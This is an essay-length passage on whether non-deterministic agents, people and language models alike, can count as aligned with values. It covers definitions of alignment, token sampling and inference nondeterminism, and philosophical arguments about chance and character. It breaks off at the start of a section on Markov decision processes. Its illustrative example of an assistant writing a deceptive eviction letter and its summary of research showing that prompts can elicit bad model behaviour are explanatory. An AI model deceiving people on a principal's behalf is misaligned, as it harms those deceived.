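# Whether non-deterministic agents, including humans, can be aligned with values

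## What "aligned" and "non-deterministic" mean

Alignment is agreement between an agent's aims or conduct and a stated standard, such as a person's intentions or a set of values. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. Managers ask whether their staff are aligned with the company's values. Since the 2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have also used the word for the problem of building machines that do what people want.

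An agent is non-deterministic, roughly, when its situation does not settle what it will do. People appear non-deterministic from the outside. An honest colleague words the same bad news differently on different days, and occasionally tells a white lie. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer the same question differently. Whether we can properly call such agents aligned depends partly on what "aligned" and "non-deterministic" mean, and each word has several senses that are easy to confuse.

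### Alignment and its standards

To call an agent aligned is to compare its conduct, aims or outcomes with a standard. "The nurse is aligned with her patient's wishes" can mean that she does as he asks, that she is trying to, or that he ends up with what he wished for. If she misreads his chart, she may be aligned in the second sense but not in the other two.

The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is about how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this behaviour alignment in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They also describe a narrower notion that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, which concerns an agent's aims. An agent is intent-aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it makes mistakes. Christiano gave the same definition, calling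 it "intent alignment", in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

The narrower notion separates an agent's intentions from its competence. An intent-aligned agent can still do damage, but only by mistake, and Kenton and colleagues think this might rule out the worst kinds of behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means for a machine to try to do something, and that it is unclear whether existing systems have intentions at all. They add that asking the system would not help, because we would not know whether to trust its answer.

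Value alignment uses a different standard, the values of a person or group, which cover more than what anyone wants at the moment. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes the goal of aligning powerful AI with human values from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote about it in 2019, and asks what "values" means. He considers six candidates: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and values proper, meaning what the agent morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it.

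Gabriel moves down the list because each candidate has a flaw. A machine that follows instructions literally can harm the person who gives them. Gabriel borrows Russell's example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. An intention can be irrational or cruel, so a machine that serves it faithfully can do harm. People's behaviour reveals addictions as well as considered choices, and a preference can be malicious even when it is fully informed. Stealing may be in a person's interest even though they have no right to do it.

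Even with the last candidate, Gabriel observes, an AI would in practice have to align with some set of beliefs about value, since it cannot copy value itself. Those beliefs can be wrong, so ethical alignment is a separate notion. Its standard is what is morally right, which may differ from what a given person or group values. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts to supply this standard. Anyone who denies that there are will need to say whose considered beliefs should take their place.

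An example shows how these notions differ. A landlady tells her assistant, who may be a person or a program, that she wants a flat empty by June, although the lease runs until December. Believing she would approve, the assistant writes to the tenant, falsely, that the building must close for repairs. The assistant is intent-aligned with her because it is trying to do what she wants. But if she values honesty and would be ashamed of the letter, the assistant has failed her values. Suppose instead that she values only the rent. The letter then matches both her wishes and her values, but it is still a lie that makes someone lose their home, so only ethical alignment fails. An assistant who understood what she wanted and refused to write the letter would be ethically aligned on this point but not intent-aligned. An assistant who wrote an honest letter offering the tenant money to leave, but posted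 it to the wrong address, would have made a mistake even though nothing was wrong with its aims.

All of these notions come in degrees. The assistant may deceive tenants in every letter or in one out of a thousand, about minor matters or about their homes, and only under pressure or at other times too. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist conception of value alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which aims at the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. A system could meet the minimalist standard and fall well short of the maximalist one. The word "aligned" is thus a little like "tall", in that a speaker who uses it without qualification has some threshold in mind. A formal definition for agents that act by probabilities has to specify what is being measured before it can set that threshold.

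### Five senses of "non-deterministic"

The oldest sense concerns physics. The philosopher Christian List defines it exactly in a paper that the journal *Noûs* published in 2014, List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*. Let h and h′ be possible histories of the world, and let hₜ be the part of h up to time t. The world is deterministic if, for any two possible histories and any time,

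hₜ = h′ₜ implies h = h′.

The same past always brings the same future. The world is indeterministic if at least two possible histories share a past and then part.

It is unsettled whether human brains are indeterministic in this sense, for reasons List gives in passing. Standard interpretations of quantum mechanics allow chance events, but some others don't, and a future unified theory may or may not keep chance events. There is also little agreement on how much, if at all, chance events at the atomic scale affect what an organism does. Even if they do affect it, we would need a further argument to show that they contribute anything better than noise.

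"Non-deterministic" can also describe how an agent selects its actions. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A deterministic policy always gives a single action probability 1, while a stochastic policy gives more than one action a positive probability in at least one situation. An agent can follow a stochastic policy even in a deterministic universe. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between soup and salad follows one even if the coin's flight obeys deterministic laws.

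Unpredictability depends on what the observer knows and can compute, as well as on the agent. Sensitivity is a separate property, in which a small change of input produces a large change of behaviour. A deterministic system can have both. For example, a hash function, which programmers use to give a file a kind of fingerprint, always produces the same fingerprint for the same file, but changing a single letter produces a quite different one that nobody can predict without running the calculation. A clerk who follows the rules with probability 0.999 in every case has a stochastic policy but is very easy to predict.

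Computer scientists have their own technical sense of "non-deterministic". A nondeterministic automaton is an idealised machine that has, for each state and input, a set of permitted next steps with no probabilities attached. It accepts an input if at least one path through those steps ends in an accepting state, however rarely the machine might take that path. List's branching histories also give possibilities without frequencies. Frequencies matter for questions about character, because a list of the things an employee might do can include "steals from the till" whether the employee steals daily or would do it once in a million shifts.

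### Several open options on top of a deterministic physics

List argues that a deterministic world can contain non-deterministic agents, although people who worry that physics leaves no room for choice often assume it can't. A psychological description of a person, in terms of beliefs, desires and surroundings, is much coarser than a complete physical description. Many physical states of the brain and the world correspond to one psychological state, which List calls an "agential state", but the agential state cannot change without some physical change.

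Suppose there are four physical states, a, b, c and d, where a always leads to c and b always leads to d. Suppose also that a and b both realise the same agential state, "looking at the menu, undecided", while c realises "orders tea" and d realises "orders coffee". The same psychological state can then be followed by either action, so the world branches at the psychological level even though every physical state has exactly one successor.

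Whether an agent is deterministic therefore depends on the level of description. An agent is deterministic at a given level if its state and situation, described at that level, allow only one action. List holds that questions about what a person can do should be answered at the level used by our best theories of human agency, in which people have more than one option. He admits that evidence could prove him wrong, since people would no longer have more than one option if psychology became deterministic. But he notes that research on genes, upbringing and income rarely explains more than part of the variation in what people do, and at most shows that these factors affect the probabilities of different actions.

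List's critics think he draws too strong a conclusion from the two levels. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model that joins the physical and agential levels, and derives from it that the agent cannot do otherwise if the physics is deterministic. *Compatibilist libertarianism*, another reply, constructs an "atomic slit case" in which physical information bears on what is possible for the agent. Both replies dispute List's claim about free will by denying that branching in a coarse description amounts to a real ability to do otherwise. These objections don't affect the small example above, which is what matters for describing how an agent behaves. Its two open options become a stochastic policy once we add how often the undecided diner is in state a and how often in state b.

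Another worry is that an agent with several open options acts at random. List takes the case of Martin Luther, who said he could do no other when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. If recanting was equally possible, why was standing firm more his own act? List answers by separating what is possible for an agent from what the agent endorses. Luther could have recanted, but doing so would have betrayed his values. List and Rabinowicz (2014) build this distinction into their account in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*. Free will is widely thought to require both open alternatives and choices that the agent intentionally endorses.

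### How a language model picks a word

In a language model, one can inspect the process that produces the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, describes the usual design. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a numerical score for every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations that are twenty tokens long.

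The standard way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax formula. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens and T, the temperature, is a positive number that the operator sets. A low temperature stretches the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Take a vocabulary of three words with scores 2, 1 and 0:

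| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| coffee | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| water | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature takes away most of the probability of "water", but not all of it. An exponential is never zero, so at any positive temperature every token keeps some probability unless the operator excludes low-scoring tokens, for instance by allowing only the k highest-scoring ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1 in six settings where models produced travel destinations, and the spread of the answers grew with the temperature in all six.

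The decoder needs a random number to draw a token, and computers ordinarily use a pseudo-random one. A generator starts from a number called the seed and computes a series that looks random but is the same each time the generator restarts from that seed. Suppose the next number, between 0 and 1, is 0.70. At T = 1, "tea" covers the range up to 0.665 and "coffee" the range from there to 0.910, so the decoder picks "coffee". At T = 0.5, "tea" covers the range up to 0.867, so the decoder picks "tea" with the same number. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that the output is a sample from a distribution when the generator's state is not fixed, and a deterministic function of its inputs once that state, the model, the text, the decoder and the numerical environment are all fixed. The user normally sees only one of these, the text.

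### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. By convention, T = 0 means greedy decoding, in which the decoder always picks the token with the highest score. This uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of that expectation. The AI company gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

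The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rejects, for this case, the popular explanation that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating the same matrix multiplication gives results identical to the last bit. When two tokens have almost equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains, a difference in the last bit can reverse their order and change the text from that point on.

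All 1,000 answers were identical when the routines added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. These routines were slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to 34.35% and let users set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable above temperature zero as well.

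Later work has found more sources of variation without settling how common it is. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a smaller model in five batch conditions. One answer departed from the reference, at token 58, which the paper treats as proof that divergence can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, which removes the influence of other users, and studied divergence caused by a server reusing stored calculations. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts diverged across six models and three benchmarks. That divergence comes from changing the number format, so it does not show how often a repeated request to one unchanged service will vary.

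Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server in its experiment is deterministic, because it returns the same answers whenever it is given exactly the same set of requests. To a single user it is non-deterministic, because the answer she gets can also depend on other people's requests, which are not part of her input. List's diner has the same structure, since a coarse description of the diner allows more than one outcome while a finer description allows only one.

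Most of this variation is harmless. Feynman's birthplace, for example, is correct in both versions. Variation matters more when a model acts as well as writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent that responds to the same complaint by asking a clarifying question on one run, checking the account first on another, and recommending that a human take the case on a third. Even a fixed seed would not make such an agent fully repeatable, because the customer database may change between runs.

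## Two arguments that alignment requires determinism

A language model can answer the same prompt well today and badly tomorrow, so some people may doubt that it can be called aligned. Two arguments support this doubt, and both apply to people as much as to machines. The argument from guarantee is that an agent's good behaviour so far doesn't settle whether it is aligned with a standard if it could still break that standard. The argument from authorship is that an act picked by chance doesn't show what the agent values.

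### The argument from guarantee

People usually ask whether an agent is aligned before they trust it with something, such as a patient or a bank account. Its past conduct interests them mainly as a sign of what it will do next. The argument starts from this use of the word:

1. An aligned agent acts in accord with the standard in every situation it might meet.
2. In at least one situation, a non-deterministic agent could act otherwise than it does.
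3. An agent that could act otherwise could act against the standard.
4. So a non-deterministic agent is not aligned, however well it has behaved so far.

Ordinary talk about character lends the first premise some support. The American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller, who wrote as R. E. Hobart, noticed that we make a prediction when we call someone "reliable" or "trustworthy". In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, Hobart (1934) imagines that you are alone in a room with £1,000 of someone else's money and could pocket it without anyone knowing. It would not insult you if someone predicted that you surely won't take it, but it would be rather insulting if they said that you are a free being and they really don't know what you will do.

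Language models make the argument look stronger. The softmax formula gives every token some probability unless the operator excludes it, so a chatbot that has never recommended a poison still has some chance of doing so. Wolf, Wies and colleagues came close to the argument from guarantee in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They assume that a model's behaviour is a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components that differ enough to tell apart. They prove that if the model has any chance of behaving in some bad way, there are prompts that bring out that behaviour, with a probability that rises with prompt length. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to anyone who looks for such prompts.

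Wolf and colleagues object to the remaining probability of bad behaviour, but they don't claim, as the argument does, that only a deterministic system can be aligned. Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, would not obviously help, since a prompt that makes a bad continuation very probable can also give it the highest score.

### What "always" would have to mean

If the first premise is about the agent's actual record, some non-deterministic agents satisfy it. The clerk who follows the rules with probability 0.999 in each case has about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred cases without a mistake. If she does, she has always followed the rules, although she could have broken them. The argument therefore needs a stricter reading, on which an aligned agent could never break the standard.

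On the strict reading, no human is aligned with anything, since anyone might do something terrible after a week without sleep. Most deterministic agents also fail. A deterministic program has exactly one response to each situation, and all of its responses would have to be acceptable, even in situations its designer never thought of. Someone could accept this and treat "aligned" as an ideal, as physicists do with "frictionless". That position is consistent, and it is sensible for an engineer who wants a proof that two trains can never enter the same stretch of track. But it makes the conclusion much less interesting, since almost nothing is aligned in this sense, mainly because the world contains more situations than anyone can prepare for.

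The premise is easier to believe if it means that an aligned agent's probability of acting in accord with the standard is above some threshold. But then the conclusion no longer follows, because the clerk's probability may well be above that threshold.

The premise could instead be about dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and an agent can have it even if those circumstances never arise. Hobart himself defines a man's character as the sum of his tendencies to action, "considered in their relative strength". Even a strong tendency doesn't always lead to the action, so an agent can be disposed to keep to the standard and still occasionally break it.

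Hobart's example of the £1,000 fits these weaker readings at least as well as the strict one. When I say that you surely won't take the money, I am not claiming that taking it is impossible for you. I would be just as sure if I learned that some quirk of your nerves gave you one chance in a billion of taking it. It would insult you if I thought the chance was substantial.

### Choosing at random among acceptable acts

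The third premise is false even if we read the first one strictly. Suppose a café's program chooses each customer's free drink by sampling one of the three words from the earlier softmax example, "tea", "coffee" and "water". The café has promised a hot drink, so the operator excludes "water". At temperature 1, the program then picks tea with probability 0.731 and coffee with probability 0.269. The next customer will certainly get a hot drink, although nobody can predict which one.

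A policy's support is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero. If every action in the support is acceptable, the agent could have acted differently but could not have violated the standard. The argument conflates these two meanings of "could act otherwise". Every non-deterministic agent could have acted differently, but the conclusion follows only if every such agent could also have violated the standard.

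This answer works only where the standard permits more than one act. If a doctor has prescribed exactly five milligrams, a nurse who varies the dose at random will sometimes get it wrong. A standard that demands the best available act also permits only one, unless two acts tie for best. Most standards that people care about are looser. For example, there are many honest ways to tell a colleague that her project has failed, and a manager who uses a different one each time is still honest.

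An agent's support is also much easier to restrict when the agent chooses from a menu than when it writes freely. Nearly all the words in instructions for making a poison are harmless individually, so an operator can't rule out the instructions by banning words. Some unacceptable text will normally stay in the support of a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs. The strict version of the argument therefore does apply to such a chatbot, and those who defend it as aligned have to appeal to its reliability or disposition instead.

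### Fixing the seed

If non-determinism were the obstacle to aligning a language model, it would be easy to remove. An operator can fix the seed, along with the rest of the software and hardware, so that the model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Doing this does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Here is a small made-up example with four prompts and four possible seeds. Each cell shows whether the answer meets the standard.

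| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | meets | meets | meets |
| B | meets | meets | fails | meets |
| C | meets | fails | meets | meets |
| D | fails | meets | meets | meets |

If the operator draws a new seed for each request, every prompt has a one in four chance of getting a bad answer. If she fixes seed 1, prompts A and D always get a bad answer and B and C never do. Only C fails under seed 2, only B fails under seed 3, and nothing fails under seed 4. The average failure rate over the four seeds is still one in four, so fixing the seed only makes failures vary between prompts instead of between repeats of the same prompt.

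On the strict reading, the operator has aligned the model with respect to these four prompts by choosing seed 4. That is a strange conclusion, because she hasn't changed anything the model learned. Users also keep writing new prompts, so her success won't last. Seed 4 may fail on a fifth prompt with the same one-in-four chance of a bad answer, and even a small change of wording can give a different result.

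Fixing the seed is useful for checking answers in advance. If a hospital uses a model to answer forty standard questions, its staff can check each answer once and know what every patient who asks that question will read. Random sampling can't guarantee this. But the guarantee depends on the staff having checked the answers, and it covers only those forty questions.

### A machine that always does the same harmful thing

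Suppose a design fault makes a hospital pump always deliver ten times the dose the nurse enters. The pump is deterministic and predictable, but it is badly misaligned with the nurse's wishes.

The argument from guarantee claims only that determinism is necessary for alignment, not that it is sufficient, so the pump doesn't refute it. But a second pump, which gives the wrong dose at random one time in a million, does raise a problem. The argument classes both pumps as not aligned, although anyone who had to be connected to one of them would choose the second without hesitation. A notion of alignment that doesn't distinguish them is of little use to the nurse.

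The faulty pump also shows that consistency makes an agent's character easier to infer, whatever it is. Hobart holds that to blame a man is to call him "a bad act-maker", which we may do even though he didn't create his own character. A person who cheated every customer in the same way would leave us in less doubt about his values than one who cheated now and then. If determinism helps with alignment at all, it may do so by tying acts to values, whether good or bad, which is the subject of the other argument.

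### The argument from authorship

A man finds a wallet and tosses a coin to decide whether to return it. It lands heads, and he returns it. The owner is happy, and the man has done what honesty requires, but few people would call him honest. The argument from authorship generalises from cases like this:

1. An agent is aligned with a set of values only if its acts express those values, and don't merely happen to agree with them.
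2. An act expresses an agent's values only if those values settle, in the situation, that the agent does this and not something else.
3. If an act is a matter of chance, the agent's values don't settle it.
4. So an agent that acts by chance is not aligned with those values, even when it does what they require.

The first premise is stricter than some uses of "aligned". The nurse who wants the right dose from her pump doesn't care whether the dose expresses anything. But people do use the word in the stricter sense for employees and friends, and for AI systems when they worry that good behaviour might be a coincidence or a pretence.

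David Hume gave a version of the argument in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He observed that an action is soon over, and that it reflects well or badly on a person only if it comes from something lasting in her character. A cruel act without such a source may be bad, but it does not reflect badly on the person. Hume concluded that morality depends on what he called necessity, by which he meant little more than a regular connection between people's motives and their actions.

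Hobart developed the thought almost two centuries later. He thought his opponents contradicted themselves by praising people for free acts while holding that a free act must not result merely from a person's character and circumstances. He argued that to call someone good because of a brave act is to say that the act came from her goodness, which his opponents denied. An undetermined act of will, he wrote, "expresses no quality". It would be as if a demon had thrown the decision into her mind, or her legs had suddenly carried her somewhere she didn't want to go.

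Hobart doesn't assert that determinism is true, and he allows that there may be small exceptions, "slight undetermined swervings", in what people do. He claims only that these reduce freedom in proportion to how undetermined the act is. At most, his argument shows that an agent's acts express its values less fully the more they depend on chance, not that a little chance destroys alignment altogether.

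Hobart's argument also requires that acts come from what the person is and cares about, and a deterministic universe doesn't ensure that. The man with the wallet is no more honest if the laws of physics fixed how his coin would land. Similarly, when a fixed seed produces the number 0.70 and the model therefore picks "coffee" over "tea", the choice is fully determined, but partly by the seed, an arbitrary number that an operator typed in and that has nothing to do with any values the model may have. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't help meet the requirement of the argument from authorship.

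### Alice's thousand replays

Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, sharpened the worry with a thought experiment in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature settles what she will do. After she decides, God returns the universe to its state just before the decision and lets it run again. He does this a thousand times. In van Inwagen's example, which *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, counting the original occasion. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance, and if it is, Alice's original decision was a matter of chance too.

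Lara Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, breaks the reasoning into steps:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the ratio of lies to truths would very probably converge on a definite number as the replays went on.
2. If it would converge, then Alice had a definite objective probability of lying before she chose.
3. If an act has a definite objective probability, it is not a free act.
4. So whatever Alice does, she does not do it freely.

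Van Inwagen was writing about free will, but the replays also bear on whether Alice's act expresses her values. She has the same values at the start of each replay, so if she is honest in one and dishonest in another, her values can't explain the difference.

According to Buchak, most critics have attacked the third step, while everyone seems to have taken the first for granted, which she thinks we have no reason to believe. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in a long series of tosses will probably be close to the coin's probability of heads. But the law applies only if there is such a probability and it stays the same from toss to toss, and the dispute is about whether Alice's choice has one. Alice might lie once, tell the truth nine times, lie ninety times, tell the truth nine hundred times, and so on. The share of lies would then swing between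 roughly 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes this unlikely, so free acts may have no objective probabilities at all.

Even if this answers the argument in Alice's case, it doesn't for a language model, because the model's tokens do have definite probabilities. Anyone with access to the model can carry out the replays by entering the same text a thousand times with fresh random numbers and counting the answers. If a definite probability is enough to stop an act from expressing values, then no answer sampled this way expresses any.

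The dispute therefore depends on whether anything is wrong with acting on definite odds. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that something is, because those who believe in undetermined free actions can't plausibly distinguish these actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as exercises of free will.

### Bob and the problem of luck

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, presents the difficulty without replays. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006) he describes Bob, who has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game. A gambler who has bet that the toss will happen at 12:02 offers him fifty dollars to delay it. Bob judges it best to keep his agreement, but at noon he decides to cheat and pretends to search his pockets for the coin.

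If Bob's decision was undetermined, there is a possible world with the same laws and the same past up to noon in which he tosses the coin on time. *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?* lists other things he might apparently have done at that moment, such as going on thinking, singing "America the Beautiful" or dancing a jig with the coin in his hand. Nothing about Bob before noon accounts for the difference between the world where he cheats and the world where he keeps his word. The difference seems to be just luck, and it seems unfair to blame him for bad luck.

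For alignment, the most troubling feature of the story is that in both worlds Bob had already judged it best to keep his word. If his values are what he judges best, then he has the same values when he cheats as when he doesn't, and watching him on one occasion tells us little about them.

Determinism may not remove this kind of luck. *The luck problem for compatibilists* argues that compatibilists, who think we could have free will even in a deterministic world, also face a problem of luck at the time of action. It calls their problem less serious by itself, but just as damaging to their account of freedom as a whole. For example, if Bob cheated because a catchy tune distracted him at noon, the tune could have completely determined his decision, and it would still have been bad luck that someone was playing it.

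Mele himself doesn't conclude that undetermined agents lack responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, he points out that agents influence their own odds. If Bob has given in to small temptations for years, he may be partly responsible for how likely he is to give in today. Tracing responsibility back this way eventually reaches a young child's first free choices, when the child has had no chance to influence the odds. Mele answers that we hold small children only slightly responsible. A boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if he might have snatched it.

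It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, since the people who train a model set its odds. But it may not need to apply, because Mele is asking what Bob deserves, while someone who asks whether an agent is aligned mostly wants to know what the agent is like. As Hobart insists, we can describe what a person is like without supposing that he made himself that way.

### Kane's reply

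By the end of the twentieth century, Hobart's opponents had a worked-out answer. One of them, Robert Kane, was a libertarian in the philosophical sense, meaning he believed that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Libertarians have long had to explain how anyone can control an undetermined action. Palmer (2025), a review of Kane's last major book, lists this problem as one of two central worries about their view.

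Kane, in *Free Will*, denies that an undetermined act must happen merely by chance. He imagines a husband who, during an argument, swings his arm down on his wife's favourite glass table, meaning to break it. Chance events in his nerves affect the force of the blow, so whether the glass will break is undetermined until the blow lands. If it does break, chance would be a poor excuse, because he was trying to break it and succeeded. Kane also imagines three assassins who each kill a prime minister. Because some had steadier arms than others, one had a 50% chance of success, another 80% and the third 100%. It would be absurd to give them fifty, eighty and a hundred years in prison, because they are equally guilty even though chance reduced the control that two of them had.

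In these examples the agent's aim is fixed and chance affects only whether he achieves it. Hobart could accept them, because the aim comes from the man's character. Kane needs a case where chance affects the aim itself. He describes a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and call for help out of conscience, and to go on out of ambition. Kane suggests that her brain makes an effort towards each choice at once, and that each effort acts as background noise that makes the other harder. It is undetermined which effort will succeed. Either way, unlike in the case where a demon throws a decision into her mind, she will have done something she was trying to do, for a reason she then endorses.

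The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. It is unclear what it would mean to try to make one particular choice. Trying to make two incompatible choices also seems irrational, though Kane replies that it can be rational when a person is torn and both motives matter to her. A deeper objection is that the husband breaks the table freely only because he freely tried to. Similarly, the businesswoman's choice would be free only if her efforts were, so Kane still has to explain what makes those efforts free.

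Kane concedes that choices like the businesswoman's are in one way arbitrary, because her reasons beforehand don't conclusively favour either option. He compares her to a novelist who hasn't yet worked out the heroine's character and does so by deciding what the heroine does next. This may be a good account of how people form their characters, but it makes it hard to know whether the businesswoman is aligned with a given set of values. If she walks on, the act is hers and expresses something she cares about, but the victim still gets no help. Kane has shown at most that an undetermined act can express an agent's values, which may not be the ones we hoped it would express.

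Applying his account to a language model would also take some work, because the account depends on the agent trying to do something and endorsing the result. It is unclear whether existing systems do either.

### Values that settle the range and the odds

A simpler reply is that the second premise of the argument from authorship is too strong. Every December Maya gives away a tenth of her income, picking at random among three charities she thinks equally good. This year she gives to a flood relief fund. Her values determined that she would give, how much, and that the money would go to a charity she believed in, but not which one. The random choice doesn't make her gift any less an expression of her generosity.

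One act can have several descriptions, and an agent's values may determine some of them and not others. If they determine every description that is relevant to the standard, it makes no difference that they leave the rest open. The café program chose only among hot drinks, and Maya chooses only among good charities. The man with the wallet is different because his values left both honesty and theft open, and he used a coin to choose between them.

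Alice and Bob are closer to the man with the wallet, since both good and bad acts are open to them. One can say that their values determine how likely each act is. Suppose Alice lies in 30% of the replays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to the luck problem that would apply to her, and Christopher Franklin has developed a more complex version of it. When she tells the truth, her wish to act rightly made this more likely and helped to cause it, and when she lies, some other desire did the same. Either way, we can explain her act, so it isn't just a matter of luck.

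The reply doesn't explain why Alice lies in one replay and tells the truth in another. She has the same desires, with the same strengths, in every replay, so even if they explain each outcome equally well, nothing about her explains the difference. But her values can explain why she lies in 30% of the replays and not in 60%. If she came to care more about honesty, the figure would fall, perhaps to 3%. The change would be clear over a few hundred replays, though not from any single one.

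The argument from authorship is therefore much stronger against someone who infers an agent's values from one undetermined act than against someone who considers everything the agent might do and how likely each act is. Still, a person who lies 3% of the time leaves to chance whether she lies, which an honest person might not do, and Hobart could fairly say that her honesty is incomplete to that extent.

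Chance can also enter earlier, before the agent applies its values. In a 1995 proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, Mele suggested that it might be undetermined which considerations come to mind while someone deliberates, although the person's judgement of them then determines what they do. Similarly, a program might generate ten drafts of a letter at random and always send the one that best meets its standard. Suppose each draft independently has an even chance of being acceptable, and the program can identify the acceptable ones. It will then send an unacceptable draft only if chance produces no acceptable ones, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

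### A fair lottery for a scarce medicine

In all the cases so far, chance was at best harmless, but in others the standard itself may require it. For example, a hospital might have one dose of a medicine and two patients, Adams and Zhang, who need it equally and would benefit equally.

The philosopher John Broome gave an account of such cases in *Fairness* (1990). He treats a person's claim to something as a reason, owed to that person, for her to have it, and holds that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Adams and Zhang have equal claims, so their claims should be satisfied equally. But they can't share the dose, and giving it to neither would waste it. A lottery gives them equal chances of getting the medicine and ensures that one of them does. Broome regards this chance as a kind of substitute for having the claim satisfied.

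A deterministic rule might instead give the dose to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Zhang would then lose to Adams every time the situation came up. If Broome is right, always following this rule would treat her unfairly, whereas drawing lots would not. When a hospital draws lots, its decision expresses its commitment to fairness partly because its values don't settle who gets the dose. Zhang would have reason to complain if they did.

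The hospital's conduct is non-deterministic in the respect patients care about, which is who gets the medicine when two claims are equal. A defender of determinism can correctly point out that the hospital may be deterministic in another respect, since it always holds a lottery in such cases, and the chance could all be in the lottery machine. But anyone who calls the hospital aligned with fairness has accepted that an agent can be aligned while chance decides what it does to people.

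Fixing the seed would do harm here. Suppose a program gives the dose to the patient listed first if its random number is below 0.5, and otherwise to the patient listed second. If the program restarts from the same seed for each pair, and so always draws 0.70, the second patient always gets the dose. A clerk who noticed this could choose who gets the dose by changing the order of the names.

Broome allows that the general good can outweigh fairness, so he doesn't think that equal claims always call for a lottery. Someone might also dispute his account by saying that a chance of the medicine is worth nothing to a patient who then doesn't get it. On this view, neither the lottery nor the alphabetical rule is worse than the other, provided that nobody adopted the rule to favour their friends. Since both possible results are acceptable, the hospital can leave the choice to chance without risk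 of breaking its standard.

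## How alignment is defined for an agent that acts by probabilities

Formal definitions of alignment use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to act by collecting numerical rewards. In that field, a policy is a set of probabilities for actions, so these definitions already cover an agent that chooses actions by probability. They are less good at distinguishing frequent small failures from rare disasters, and they assume that someone can express the standard for alignment in numbers.

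### States, actions, rewards and expected value

The usual framework is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is. For a robot that carries medicine around a hospital, the state includes where the robot is, what it is carrying and who is in its way. Its actions are the moves it can make, and a state in which the patient has the right medicine might have a reward of 10.

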